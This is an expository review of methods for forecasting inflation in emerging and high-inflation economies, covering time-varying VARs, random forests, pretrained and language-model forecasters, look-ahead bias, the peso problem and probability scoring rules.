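Suppose a fixed-mean model has beaten a last-value forecast by an average of 0.1 a month in log likelihood for 20 years, then loses to it by 2 a month after a location shift. Without forgetting, the last-value forecast takes 13 months to get more than half the weight. With a forgetting factor of 0.99 it takes five months, and with 0.95 it takes one. But at 0.95 the weights depend mostly on the last couple of years, so a few months of lucky forecasts can also change them.

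D'Amato, Garegnani and Blanco (2008), in *Forecasting Inflation in Argentina*, found that some combinations of forecasts were more accurate over a one-year horizon than the best single model.

### A test in nine emerging economies

The broadest comparison of these models outside the rich countries is Mandalinci's *Forecasting Inflation in Emerging Markets* (2015). It covers nine of the 14 countries in the Duncan and Martínez-García study, including Turkey, with data from 1979 and test forecasts for 2001–14. Mandalinci tested ten models against a one-lag autoregression. The ten included the Stock–Watson model and three versions of a VAR of inflation, output growth and the interest rate: one with fixed coefficients, one with coefficients re-estimated on the latest 40 quarters, and one with both coefficients and volatility changing over time.

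The Stock–Watson model had the lowest average RMSPE at every horizon. The ratio of its RMSPE to that of the autoregression averaged 0.86 at one quarter, 0.73 at four and 0.71 at twelve. The time-varying VAR came second, with average ratios of 0.88, 0.79 and 0.75. The VAR with fixed coefficients improved only slightly on the autoregression, with average ratios of 0.97, 0.94 and 0.94.

The next table gives the ratios by country for forecasts 12 quarters ahead. Ratios below 1 mean the method was more accurate than an autoregression. The last column repeats Duncan and Martínez-García's results for the four-quarter average, which they compared with a two-lag autoregression over 2000–16.

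| Country | Stock–Watson model | Time-varying VAR | VAR, latest 40 quarters | Four-quarter average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Turkey | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Chile | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Philippines | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| South Africa | 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Indonesia | 1.02 | 0.86 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Malaysia | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
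| Thailand | 1.06 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.17 |
| India | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| **Average** | **0.71** | **0.75** | **0.76** | **0.74** |

Mandalinci concludes that models with changing parameters and volatility forecast best. However, the four-quarter average in the last column has no estimated parameters, and its record is almost the same, country by country, as that of the Stock–Watson model. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from dropping an outdated mean, which the simple average also does. The two studies used different benchmarks and slightly different periods, so small differences between the columns mean little. In Turkey, though, the Stock–Watson model may have had a real advantage.

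The models' relative accuracy also depended on the period. Around the peak of the 2008 financial crisis, the Stock–Watson model was no more accurate than the autoregression at forecasting inflation four quarters ahead, while the time-varying VAR did better. In a crisis, past inflation alone may be a poor guide to future inflation, while output and interest rates already reflect the change in conditions.

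The case for changing volatility is stronger when the test covers the whole probability forecast. Mandalinci measured this with the log score, the logarithm of the probability density that a model assigned to the actual outcome. One quarter ahead, the Stock–Watson model averaged −1.31 and the fixed VAR −1.96, so the Stock–Watson model's density for the outcomes was about 1.9 times as high. Two other models had drifting coefficients but fixed volatility. One of them assigned almost no probability to the actual figure in five of the nine countries. Its log score in Turkey was −26, even though its central forecasts there were 20% more accurate than the autoregression's. The drifting coefficients had probably absorbed so much of the past variation that the estimated variance of the remaining shocks was tiny.

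International data gave conflicting results for Turkey. When Mandalinci added factors that summarise output growth and inflation in other countries to the fixed VAR, its RMSPE rose at every horizon, from 0.85 to 1.06 times the autoregression's at one quarter. *Forecasting Türkiye Local Inflation With Global Factors* (2025) found that factors drawn only from other emerging markets reduced forecast errors. Mandalinci's factors came mostly from rich economies, which could explain the difference. *Time-Varying Inflation Co-Movement* (Tunç, Nazlıoğlu and Yücel, 2026) split inflation into global, group and national components and found that national ones still dominate in developing countries, which limits what any international factor can add.

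### Tests at Argentina's central bank

In *Forecasting Inflation in Argentina*, Garegnani and Gómez Aguirre of Argentina's central bank tested Bayesian VARs on a more volatile economy, using monthly data from January 2004 to July 2017. For most of the years in which the official price index was unreliable, they used a provincial index and later the city of Buenos Aires index instead. Their small model contains inflation, economic activity and a deposit rate, and the large one adds variables such as the exchange rate, money and cement sales. Both have fixed coefficients, which the researchers re-estimated on a rolling window.

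| Months ahead | Small model's RMSPE ÷ autoregression's | Large model's RMSPE ÷ autoregression's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Both models beat the autoregression, although the large model's lead at six months was significant only at the 10% level. Neither model was significantly better than the other at any horizon. These results probably overstate the accuracy of the Bayesian models, because Garegnani and Gómez Aguirre used the whole sample, including data that a forecaster in 2012 would not have had, to decide how strongly to pull the coefficients towards their starting values.

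They also tried to model a change of regime. The central bank began targeting inflation in September 2016, so they added a variable that lets average inflation shift from November. They describe its effect as significant, but their estimates do not support this. The coefficient is −0.20 in the small model, with a 95% interval from −0.48 to 0.09, and close to zero in the large one. Nine months of data were not enough to show whether the new regime had lowered inflation.

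*Forecasting Inflation in Argentina* (D'Amato, Gómez Aguirre and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison to time-varying VARs and Phillips curves, one of which included money. Neither study could test its models on the 2023 devaluation.

### Why flexibility often fails to pay

More flexible models have more parameters to estimate from the same data. As a rule of thumb, errors in estimating k coefficients from n observations add k/n times the noise variance to the mean squared error. With nine fixed coefficients and 20 years of monthly data, this raises the RMSPE by about 2%. If the model lets the coefficients drift with a gain of 10%, the estimates rest on the equivalent of only 19 months of data, and the RMSPE rises by about 21%. The true coefficients have to drift a lot before tracking them improves the forecasts overall. For this reason, *Exploring Monetary Policy Shocks with Large-Scale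 Bayesian VARs* (2025) keeps the coefficients on past values fixed and lets only other parts of its model vary.

The volatility of the shocks may be changing, rather than the coefficients. The same paper cites work by Christopher Sims and Tao Zha, who found clear changes in the volatility of American data but little sign that the coefficients had changed. In a model with fixed volatility, a run of large shocks can look like drift in the coefficients. Changing volatility can also be modelled in too much detail. In *Large Bayesian Tensor VARs with Stochastic Volatility* (2024), a version with a simpler pattern of volatility tended to forecast better than a more flexible one.

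The overall gain from letting parameters change is hard to measure. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) compares a VAR whose coefficients and volatility change over time to an otherwise identical VAR that keeps them fixed. The changing version did better on average, but the 90% confidence band runs from an 18% improvement to a 14.4% loss. This fits the mixed record of such models in emerging economies, where they did badly at long horizons in the 14-country study but well in Azerbaijan.

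Restricting how the coefficients drift can improve forecasts. Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović (2025), in *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions*, argue that most coefficients change together because the same few shocks drive them. They replaced each coefficient's separate random walk with a few common factors, which improved forecasts for the United States.

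Their theory also implies that if the true relationships are curved and people understand how the economy works, a linear model's coefficients will appear to drift even when no policy rule has changed. Inflation's response to the exchange rate may be an example, since it rises with the size of a devaluation. A drifting coefficient would increase after a large devaluation and then decline slowly over the following calm months, so it would be too low again when the next large devaluation came.

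## Machine-learning forecasts

Machine-learning methods are an alternative to linear models with drifting coefficients. They can fit a nonlinear relationship without the forecaster specifying its shape beforehand. The random forest, which averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, is among the most popular of these methods for forecasting inflation.

### How a random forest makes a forecast

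A decision tree sorts past months into groups and forecasts the average outcome in the current month's group. To build one, the computer tries every threshold of every predictor, such as "inflation above 4% last month". It splits the months in two at the threshold that gives the smallest forecast errors, then splits each group again in the same way until the tree reaches a set depth.

A single tree usually fits the past too closely to forecast well. A forest therefore averages the forecasts of many trees, each grown on a different random sample of months and using a random subset of the predictors at each split. *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) draws the samples in blocks of consecutive months to preserve their order, but notes that the mathematical theory of forests covers only independent observations, and monthly inflation rates are not independent.

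Suppose the training data contain six months in which inflation of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6% was followed a month later by 2, 1, 4, 3, 6 and 5%. The best tree with three groups splits the months at 2.5% and 4.5%, and its forecasts are the group averages of 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5%. If inflation jumps to 12%, or even 25%, the new month falls into the top group, so the forecast is 5.5%.

A random forest, which averages many trees, has the same ceiling. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out that every forecast from a forest is a weighted average of outcomes in the training data, so it can never exceed the highest of them. The table compares the tree with a least-squares line and with two ways of raising the ceiling.

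| Inflation this month (%) | Tree (%) | Straight line (%) | Tree fitted to changes (%) | Line plus tree fitted to its errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 12 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 12.0 | 10.9 |
| 25 | 5.5 | 21.3 | 25.0 | 21.7 |

*The last two columns keep the same three groups of months.*

A tree fitted to changes predicts how much inflation will rise or fall and adds that to the latest rate. It still can't predict a rise larger than any in its training data, but it starts from the current level. The last column follows the method of *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, which fits a linear regression first, then a forest to what the regression leaves unexplained. *Progression* (2024) simulated test data far outside the training range, and ordinary forests did worst in every case. Forests that fit a local line instead of a local average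 did much better.

Penalised linear models and neural networks have no such ceiling. The lasso, ridge and elastic net are linear regressions that shrink their coefficients towards zero, so they can use many predictors without fitting too much noise. A neural network passes weighted sums of the predictors through simple nonlinear functions, often in several layers. But data in which inflation never exceeds 6% can't show how well either kind of model forecasts when inflation is 25%.

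### Argentina from 2022 to 2024

A random forest cannot forecast inflation above the highest rate in its training data, which was a problem in Argentina. After the government fixed the peso in 1991, monthly inflation never rose much above 10% until 2023, when it reached 25.5% in December. *Pronóstico de inflación de corto plazo en Argentina con modelos Random Forest* (Forte, 2024) therefore uses data starting in 1962, which include the high inflation of the 1970s and 1980s. Few monthly series go back that far, which limited the choice of predictors, and none of the 13 variables used measures expectations directly.

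His forest has 500 trees and forecasts inflation for the current month or the next. He tested it on the 24 months from August 2022 to July 2024, re-estimating it each month. He compared its forecasts with those of other models and the median forecast in the REM, the central bank's survey of forecasters. The errors below are mean absolute errors, which give large misses less weight than the RMSPE does.

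| Forecast | Average absolute error (points of monthly inflation) |
|---|---|
| REM, survey closest to the outcome | 0.85 |
| Ridge regression | 1.25 |
| Random forest | 1.31 |
| Lasso | 1.42 |
| REM, one survey earlier | 1.60 |
| ARMA (a model of past inflation and past errors) | 1.70 |

Forte concludes that the forest is about as accurate as the analysts, since the gap is not statistically significant, but its average error was about 50% larger than that of the later survey. The comparison with the earlier survey gives the forest an advantage, because it uses the exchange rate of the month it is forecasting. Its forecast for December 2023 could therefore take account of the devaluation, which happened after the analysts were surveyed in late November.

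He found several nonlinear relationships. The official exchange rate had a larger effect on predicted inflation when it moved a lot, and when the central bank's net reserves were below about $2 billion. The gap between the official and parallel exchange rates mattered more once it exceeded 60%. These relationships suggest when a devaluation is most dangerous, but they did not measurably improve the forecasts. Ridge regression, which is linear, was as accurate as the forest.

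### Energy prices and the Bolivian crisis

İldeş's *When Do Tree-Based Models Fail?* (2026) forecasts consumer energy prices one month ahead in Turkey, South Africa, Mexico and Poland. With data for 2002–22, no model beat a forecast that repeats the last observed value on average, and in some countries the tree-based models were significantly worse. They did worst relative to that forecast when energy inflation was high, which İldeş attributes to the ceiling on their forecasts.

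The pattern was similar across the four countries, but whether it is statistically significant for all four together depends on how the test handles the correlation between them. Energy prices in different countries often rise together when oil prices rise, so four countries provide much less evidence than four independent experiments would. The models also used only past energy inflation, and a forest that included oil prices or the exchange rate might have done better.

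Mora Barrenechea (2025), in *Forecasting Inflation in Times of Stability and Crisis*, tested forecasts of overall inflation in Bolivia during a crisis. Monthly inflation averaged 0.33% from 2000 to 2023 and 1.32% from January 2024 to August 2025, peaking at 5.21% in June 2025. The study trained several models on data for 2002–23 and tested them on 2024. XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, fitting each to the errors of the earlier ones, was generally the most accurate, but no model predicted the surge in the second half of 2024. The random forest had forecast very well in 2022 and 2023 but became much less accurate in 2024.

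The models could learn little from Bolivia's past about the effects of a sharp depreciation. The official exchange rate had moved only gradually before 2011 and had been fixed since. A parallel market reappeared only in early 2023, so the training data contained less than a year of parallel rates. In a forest that included the parallel rate, the previous month's inflation accounted for 94% of the measured importance of all predictors.

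Retraining did not solve the problem either. With data up to June 2025, the best models based on past inflation alone predicted that the surge would subside rapidly over the rest of the year. The main test covers only 12 months, so the ranking of the models is weak evidence. Their shared failure is more informative, because it included models with no upper limit on their forecasts.

### When extrapolation does harm

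Being unable to extrapolate can also be an advantage. Medeiros, Schütte and Soussi (2023), in *Global Inflation*, built separate models for 91 countries, using each country's past inflation and the latest inflation in the other 90 as predictors. They estimated each model on a rolling window of about 20 years and tested it on 2000–19. The table shows each model's RMSPE divided by that of a simple benchmark, so figures below 1 mean the model was more accurate.

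| Model | 91 countries, 1 month | 91 countries, 12 months | Brazil, 1 month | Brazil, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.81 | 1.15 | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| Elastic net | 0.79 | 1.13 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| Neural network | 0.78 | 1.06 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Random forest | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.13 |

At one month, the benchmark is the last-value forecast, which is easy to beat here because the data are not seasonally adjusted and only the models allow for the time of year. At 12 months, the benchmark is average inflation over the last 12 months, which is close to the four-quarter average forecast. Only the forest beat this benchmark, by 3%.

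The Brazilian results show why the forest forecast more accurately than the other models. Brazil's very high inflation ended in 1994, so for most of the test period the estimation window still contained months of extreme inflation. Those months largely determine the coefficients of a linear model, and they affect a neural network too. A forest can group them separately, so that they hardly influence forecasts made when inflation is 0.5% a month. It is therefore well suited to the period after a stabilisation, but not to one in which inflation rises to a new peak.

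Medeiros and his co-authors also measured how much the forest gains from nonlinearity. For each tree, they fitted a linear regression on its selected predictors, then averaged the regressions' forecasts. The forest's RMSPE was 4% lower than this linear version's at one month and 9% lower at 12 months. Some of this gain may come from countries like Brazil, where the forest avoids a bad extrapolation, rather than from capturing a useful nonlinear relationship.

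Neural networks did well in more stable economies. In *Inflation Forecasting In Emerging Markets*, Mahajan and Srinivasan (2020) used them to reduce forecast errors for India by 44% to 63% at horizons beyond one month, compared with a moving average and a seasonal time-series model. For China, the reduction was 5% to 33%.

### Can one country learn from another?

A country that has never had 20% monthly inflation has no data of its own on what happens next, so a forecaster can train the model on data from countries that have. How much this helps depends on how the forecaster uses that data.

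Medeiros and his co-authors used foreign inflation only as a predictor. That helps when a shock hits many countries at once, and *Forecasting Türkiye Local Inflation With Global Factors* found a similar benefit from inflation in other emerging markets. But the outcomes in the training data still come from one country, so a random forest for Bolivia with Argentine inflation among its predictors still can't forecast a rate higher than any Bolivia had in the training period.

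Pooled training removes this limit by treating months from all countries as one data set. But similar inflation rates can be followed by very different ones. In Israel and Argentina, monthly inflation fell from around 30% to just under 4% after the stabilisation plans of 1985. A pooled tree that grouped Argentina's December 2023 with the last months before those falls would have forecast about 4% for January 2024, when the actual rate was 20.6%.

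Israel and Argentina froze prices in 1985, so adding price freezes as a predictor would separate these cases from those without a freeze. To form another group, the forecaster would then need enough months of very high inflation without a freeze under governments cutting their deficits. Pooling data across countries adds known regimes, but someone still has to decide which foreign episodes are comparable.

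### Pretrained time-series models

Pretrained time-series models take pooling much further. Developers train one large neural network on thousands or millions of series, and users apply it to a new series without re-estimating its parameters. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) argues that these models are most useful where conditions change quickly or data are scarce, which describes most high-inflation economies.

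In March 2026 researchers at the Bank for International Settlements published BISTRO, a model of this type for economic data (Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing BISTRO*). They started from MOIRAI, an existing model trained on 27 billion observations. Only about 0.1% of these were economic or financial, and MOIRAI did poorly on economic series. The researchers then trained it further on 4,925 economic series from 63 economies. Training the same network on the economic data alone gave weaker results.

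BISTRO uses a mechanism called attention, which replaces fixed coefficients with weights that depend on the latest data. The network gives each stretch of past data a score for its relevance to the forecast, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of stretch j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all stretches

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. After a jump in inflation the scores change, so the network can immediately rely less on the calm years. Koyuncu and colleagues say the model therefore adapts to structural breaks without re-estimation. However, the rule that turns data into scores stays fixed after training. The model can respond well to a break that resembles those in its training data, but it may not respond sensibly to a new kind of break.

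Direct evidence on machine-learning forecasts of high inflation is scarce. *Chronos-2* (2026) tests a pretrained model on the components of German consumer prices from 2021 to 2025. When the model forecast each component separately, it was about as accurate as standard automatic methods. Linsky's *Forecasting Food Inflation in Real Time with Tabular Foundation Models* reports a better result for American food prices. From December 2023 to December 2025, the pretrained model TabPFN explained 69% of the variation, while every other method did worse than forecasting the average. Both countries had low inflation by Argentine or Turkish standards, and Linsky's test covers two years after a surge, not the surge itself.

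### When the training data contain the answer

A pretrained model may have an unfair advantage in tests on past data, because its training data can include the outcomes it is asked to forecast or events that came after them. Forecasters call this look-ahead bias. BISTRO's test years include 1995, 2005 and 2015, and its developers left those years out of the training data but kept later ones. The network could therefore learn how the world economy developed from 1996 onwards before "forecasting" 1995. A researcher can check for memorised series by testing a model on artificial data, as *The Promise of Time-Series Foundation Models for Agricultural Forecasting* (2026) does with simulated commodity prices.

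The risk of lookahead bias is greater with language models, whose training text includes news reports, official statistics and later commentary. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) distinguishes two conditions for this bias. The model must have absorbed the outcome during training, and that information must affect the forecast. Telling the model to ignore later events addresses only the second condition, and may not work.

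Gonzalez (2026), in *Previsión de la inflación mediante inteligencia artificial*, tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, on Argentine inflation. For each month from January 2023 to August 2024, she gave the model the previous six monthly inflation rates and asked for forecasts for that month and the next six. She told it not to use later information, and repeated the question once for each REM participant. The model's training data ran to October 2023. The table combines her monthly results for the median forecasts.

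| Forecasts made in | Months forecast, relative to the end of training | RMSPE, GPT-4o mini (points) | RMSPE, REM (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2023 | All before | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| May–October 2023 | Some before, some after | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| November 2023 – August 2024 | All after | 4.8 | 3.0 |

GPT-4o mini matched the analysts only in the period that its training data covered. Look-ahead bias could explain this pattern, but so could the devaluation, which came after the training data ended. The model was probably not just repeating published figures, because it failed to predict the August 2023 jump in inflation. In late November 2023 the analysts knew who had won the presidential election, while the model had only six inflation rates. Its RMSPE for the next seven months was 9.0 points, compared with 4.1 for the analysts.

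Gonzalez found no significant difference between the two over the whole period, but a few extreme months dominate that test. GPT-4o mini did beat the last-value forecast at every horizon. *Ask, Think, Predict* (Gómez García, Manzano Quiroga and Bernasconi, 2025) reports a similar pattern for Argentine GDP. Google's Gemini was about as accurate as the REM one quarter ahead, but became less accurate when the policy regime changed.

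More capable models are now available, but they are even harder to test on 2023 because their training data contain much more about that year. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) suggests several checks. One is to compare two models whose training data end at different dates, to see whether the older one becomes less accurate than the newer one after its data end. Another is to ask a model what it recalls about past exchange rates and use its answers as a benchmark.

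The most reliable check is to record forecasts before the outcome occurs. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) collected ChatGPT's forecasts of American inflation in real time and found them largely inaccurate and out of date. Its "forecasts" of past inflation, however, were as good as those of standard methods. This is a strong reason to distrust tests of language models on past data, including favourable ones from high-inflation countries.

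### Curves and changed processes

A flexible model can help when inflation has a nonlinear but stable relationship with its predictors and the training data cover the relevant range. It can also distinguish between two regimes if it has data from both and a predictor that indicates which one applies, as low reserves may before a currency crisis.

A random forest cannot learn a new process from old data. Suppose a 10% rise in the dollar used to raise prices by 2% within a month, because few firms changed their prices that often. If firms now reprice more often and the same rise adds 4%, a forest that had learned the old relationship perfectly would still predict 2%. It may also need more new data than a linear model with an intercept correction, because it averages over groups of similar months and has to fill whole groups with months from the new regime. Fitting the forest to changes in inflation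 reduces this disadvantage, because the forecast then starts from the latest rate, which already reflects part of the new process.

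## Judgement, scenarios and probability forecasts

A forecaster often learns of a change before it appears in inflation data. Governments announce reforms, elections have fixed dates, and anyone can compare a central bank's reserves with the dollars it needs to defend a peg. Past inflation rates contain none of this information, so the forecaster has to use judgement to include it.

It is usually easier to see that a policy will end than to say when. In 1994 Mexico kept the peso within a band against the dollar. Its current-account deficit reached about 8% of GDP that year, its reserves fell by about two-thirds, and the government issued more than $25 billion of short-term debt indexed to the dollar, according to Truman, an economist at the Federal Reserve. The devaluation on 20 December still surprised financial markets. A peg with a 5% chance of breaking each month has a 54% chance of surviving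 a year, so a forecaster who correctly judges it unsustainable and predicts a devaluation within twelve months is more likely to be wrong than right.

Election dates help forecasters judge when a devaluation will come. Frankel (2004) cites an older finding by Richard Cooper that political leaders lost office within a year of a devaluation 30% of the time, compared with 14% in a control group. Some leaders may have lost office because of the crisis that forced the devaluation, but the figures still give a government reason to wait until after a vote. Both of Argentina's large devaluations in 2023 came shortly after a vote.

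### Conditioning on a policy path

The simplest way to use such knowledge is to forecast inflation assuming the government follows a particular policy. For example, suppose monthly inflation follows the equation π(t) = 0.2 + 0.6π(t−1) + 0.3d(t), where d is monthly depreciation. Inflation is 4% a month, and the government promises to hold depreciation to 2% a month. If it keeps that promise, the forecast for the third month is 2.4%.

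Suppose the currency actually loses 6% a month and inflation in the third month is 6%. With the actual depreciation, the equation gives 4.8%. The broken promise therefore accounts for 2.4 points of the 3.6-point forecast error, and the equation accounts for the other 1.2.

The IMF makes conditional forecasts of this kind when it lends to a government. Its $44 billion loan to Argentina in 2022 came with a plan to reduce inflation from 51% at the end of 2021 to 33% by the end of 2024, mainly by phasing out the central bank's financing of the budget. By late 2023 inflation had passed 200%. The IMF's *Ex-Post Evaluation of Exceptional Access Under the 2022 Extended Fund Facility Arrangement* (2025) describes how the government abandoned its commitments before the 2023 elections. But the government had met the key targets for the end of 2022, and inflation that year was still about 95%. The forecast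 failed even though its condition had largely held, partly because the IMF had not fully allowed for the rise in commodity prices after Russia invaded Ukraine.

### Adding the effect of a policy change

Statistical forecasts that adapt quickly have an odd weakness. Suppose a finance minister receives the best available forecast, dislikes it and announces a drastic change of policy. If the forecasting method includes no policy variables, the forecast stays the same. Hendry and Mizon (1999), in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, propose a correction from a second model that does include them:

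new forecast = statistical forecast + (policy model's forecast with the change − its forecast without the change)

Suppose inflation is 5% a month and the government slows depreciation from 5% to 2% a month. The table uses the equation above as the policy model and the last observed inflation rate as the statistical forecast.

| Months ahead | Last-value forecast (%) | Policy model, no change (%) | Policy model, with change (%) | Combined forecast (%) |
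|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

If the policy model's intercept is out of date, both of its forecasts are wrong by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes the error. The correction reduces the average error even if the estimated effect is inaccurate, as long as the estimate has the right sign and is less than double the true effect.

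Hendry and Mizon tested the method on British consumer spending after the oil crisis of 1973–74. Their policy model forecast badly because it left out inflation. They then simulated a tax cut that raised incomes by 2.5%. In the table, the RMSPE is calculated from the means and standard deviations of the errors they report, and a positive error means spending was higher than forecast.

| Forecast | Average error, first 4 quarters (points) | RMSPE, first 4 quarters | Average error, all 8 quarters (points) | RMSPE, all 8 quarters |
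|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical forecast | 2.3 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Policy model | −0.8 | 2.0 | −3.5 | 4.8 |
| Statistical forecast plus policy effect | −0.1 | 0.9 | −1.6 | 2.2 |

The combined forecast was by far the best over four quarters. Over eight, the statistical forecast alone did slightly better, because its errors happened to offset the effect of the tax cut. The test favoured the combination, because the size of the tax cut was known and consumers responded to it as they had to earlier changes in income. Hendry and Mizon describe their result as closer to an "existence theorem" than a "practical manifesto".

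If the new policy has only a 50% chance of lasting three months and would have no effect if abandoned, the correction for the third month should be 0.9 points instead of 1.8.

### The peso problem

Weighting outcomes by their probabilities can produce a forecast that matches none of them. Suppose a currency peg has a 70% chance of holding next month, which would mean inflation of 4%, and a 30% chance of breaking, which would mean inflation of 20%. The mean forecast is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 8.8%, and the median is 4%. Inflation will not be near 8.8% in either case, and a forecast of 4% leaves out the 30% chance that it will be 20%.

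The mean has a lower RMSPE than the median (7.3 points compared with 8.8), but the median has a lower average absolute error (4.8 points compared with 6.7), so which is better depends on the score. When a survey publishes only one number per person, readers cannot tell whether each participant meant the mean or the median.

The mean forecast also produces long runs of errors in the same direction. With a lower break probability of 5% a month, the mean forecast is 4.8%, which is 0.8 points too high on average as long as the peg holds. The peg has a 29% chance of holding for two years. If it does, and monthly noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the average error over those two years would have a t-ratio of about −3.9. A standard test would then reject the hypothesis that the forecasts are unbiased, even though the forecaster had the probabilities exactly right.

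Economists call this the peso problem. Mexican bank deposits paid much higher interest than American ones, even though Mexico had held the peso at a fixed rate against the dollar for more than 20 years. Milton Friedman, who is usually credited with the term, reasoned that savers feared a devaluation. In 1976 the government let the peso float, and it fell by 46%. If a devaluation would cause a loss of that size, an interest gap of 4 percentage points a year would fairly compensate savers for about a 9% chance of one.

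The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) describes how prices that allow for an extreme possibility make markets look flawed even when they are not. *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior* uses a formal model to show that fully rational investors can make errors that look predictable afterwards.

The same reasoning applies when people doubt a reform. Argentine forecasters overestimated 2024 inflation by 95 percentage points, and some of that error may have been a reasonable allowance for the risk of a collapse that did not happen.

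### Checking the probabilities

One objection is that forecasters can use the peso problem to excuse any error. Someone whose inflation forecasts were too high for years can always point to a disaster that might have occurred, and nobody can observe how probable that disaster was.

Testing a forecaster's probabilities takes many episodes, and the probabilities must be stated beforehand. If they are well calibrated, events given a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time. Suppose a forecaster gives 40 pegs in different countries and years a 30% chance of breaking, so that about 12 should break. If only four do, the forecaster has probably exaggerated the risk, because correct probabilities would produce four or fewer breaks only 0.3% of the time. With five pegs the check is nearly useless, since all five would survive 17% of the time even if the probabilities were correct.

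Forty cases may also contain less information than they seem to, because currency crises often spread from one country to another. Calibration is not enough by itself either, because a forecaster who knows that 30% of such pegs break could give each one a 30% chance and be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing weak pegs from strong ones.

### Scoring a probability forecast

A full probability forecast can show both peaks in the example, so it needs a score that uses the whole distribution. In a more realistic version of the example, inflation varies around 4% with a standard deviation of 1 point if the peg holds, and around 20% with a standard deviation of 3 points if it breaks.

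Many forecasters instead publish a single bell curve. One with the same mean and variance would centre on 8.8%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points. The usual check is interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated range. The bell curve passes this check because its 90% interval, from −3.6% to 21.2%, contains inflation 90% of the time. But it assigns a 30% probability to inflation between 7% and 13%, when the true probability is under 1%.

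The log score does detect the wrong shape, because it depends on the probability density at the actual outcome. An alternative is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues define as:

CRPS = average |X − y| − ½ × average |X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term measures how far the forecast is from the outcome, and the second corrects for how spread out the forecast is. The CRPS is in percentage points and, unlike the log score, is better when lower. *Predicting Inflation* (2010) notes that the CRPS of a single-number forecast equals its absolute error, so the CRPS can be used to compare probability forecasts directly with single-number forecasts.

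The table scores three forecasts for outcomes of exactly 4% and 20%, with averages that give these outcomes weights of 70% and 30%.

| Forecast | Log score if peg holds | Log score if it breaks | Average log score | CRPS if peg holds | CRPS if it breaks | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two scenarios | −1.3 | −3.2 | −1.9 | 1.6 | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| Single bell curve | −3.1 | −4.0 | −3.4 | 2.9 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
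| Peg certain to hold | −0.9 | −128.9 | −39.3 | 0.2 | 15.4 | 4.8 |

The correct forecast has the best average on both measures because both are "proper" scores, meaning that forecasters can't expect to gain by stating probabilities they don't believe. But the log score penalizes overconfidence much more heavily than the CRPS. Compared with the two-scenario forecast, someone who was certain the peg would hold would need about 350 calm months to make up for one break on the log score, and only five or six on the CRPS.

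Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) partly because extreme outcomes affect it less. They also see an advantage in how it rewards probability placed close to the outcome. With two-peaked risks, however, this can favour the wrong forecast. When the peg breaks, the bell curve gets a better CRPS than the correct two-peaked forecast because it put more probability on rates such as 12% or 15%, which were never likely.

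Surveys often ask for the probabilities of a few ranges instead of a full distribution. *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020) describes two scores for such forecasts. Suppose the ranges are below 10%, 10–20% and above 20%, and inflation turns out to be above 20%. One forecaster gave these ranges probabilities of 30%, 70% and 0%, and another gave 70%, 30% and 0%. The Brier score, which averages the squared errors of the separate probabilities, is 0.53 for both. The ranked score uses cumulative probabilities, so it also reflects how far the forecasts were from the range that occurred. It is 1.09 for the first forecaster and 1.49 for the second, where lower is better.

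*Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025) explains that a central bank most concerned about surges in inflation can use a version of these scores that gives more weight to high inflation rates. It should not score only the months in which inflation surged, because a forecaster who predicted a surge every month would then get the best score.

### What bond prices imply

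Investors also reveal a forecast when they choose between ordinary bonds and bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. The inflation rate at which both pay the same is called break-even inflation:

break-even inflation = (1 + ordinary yield) / (1 + yield above inflation) − 1

If an ordinary one-year bond yields 34% and an indexed one yields 5% above inflation, break-even inflation is 27.6%.

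In January 2026, break-even inflation gave a better forecast for Argentina than analysts did. It rose from 22% to 28% for the year after the government linked its exchange-rate band to past inflation, according to figures from the research institute Fundación Mediterránea in El Cronista (2026). The newspaper's own survey of analysts gave 22.6%, and the outcome looks likely to be about 31%. Bond prices implied monthly inflation of about 2.2% in the first half and 1.9% in the second. Monthly inflation averaged 2.6% in the first half and looks likely to match the implied rate in the second.

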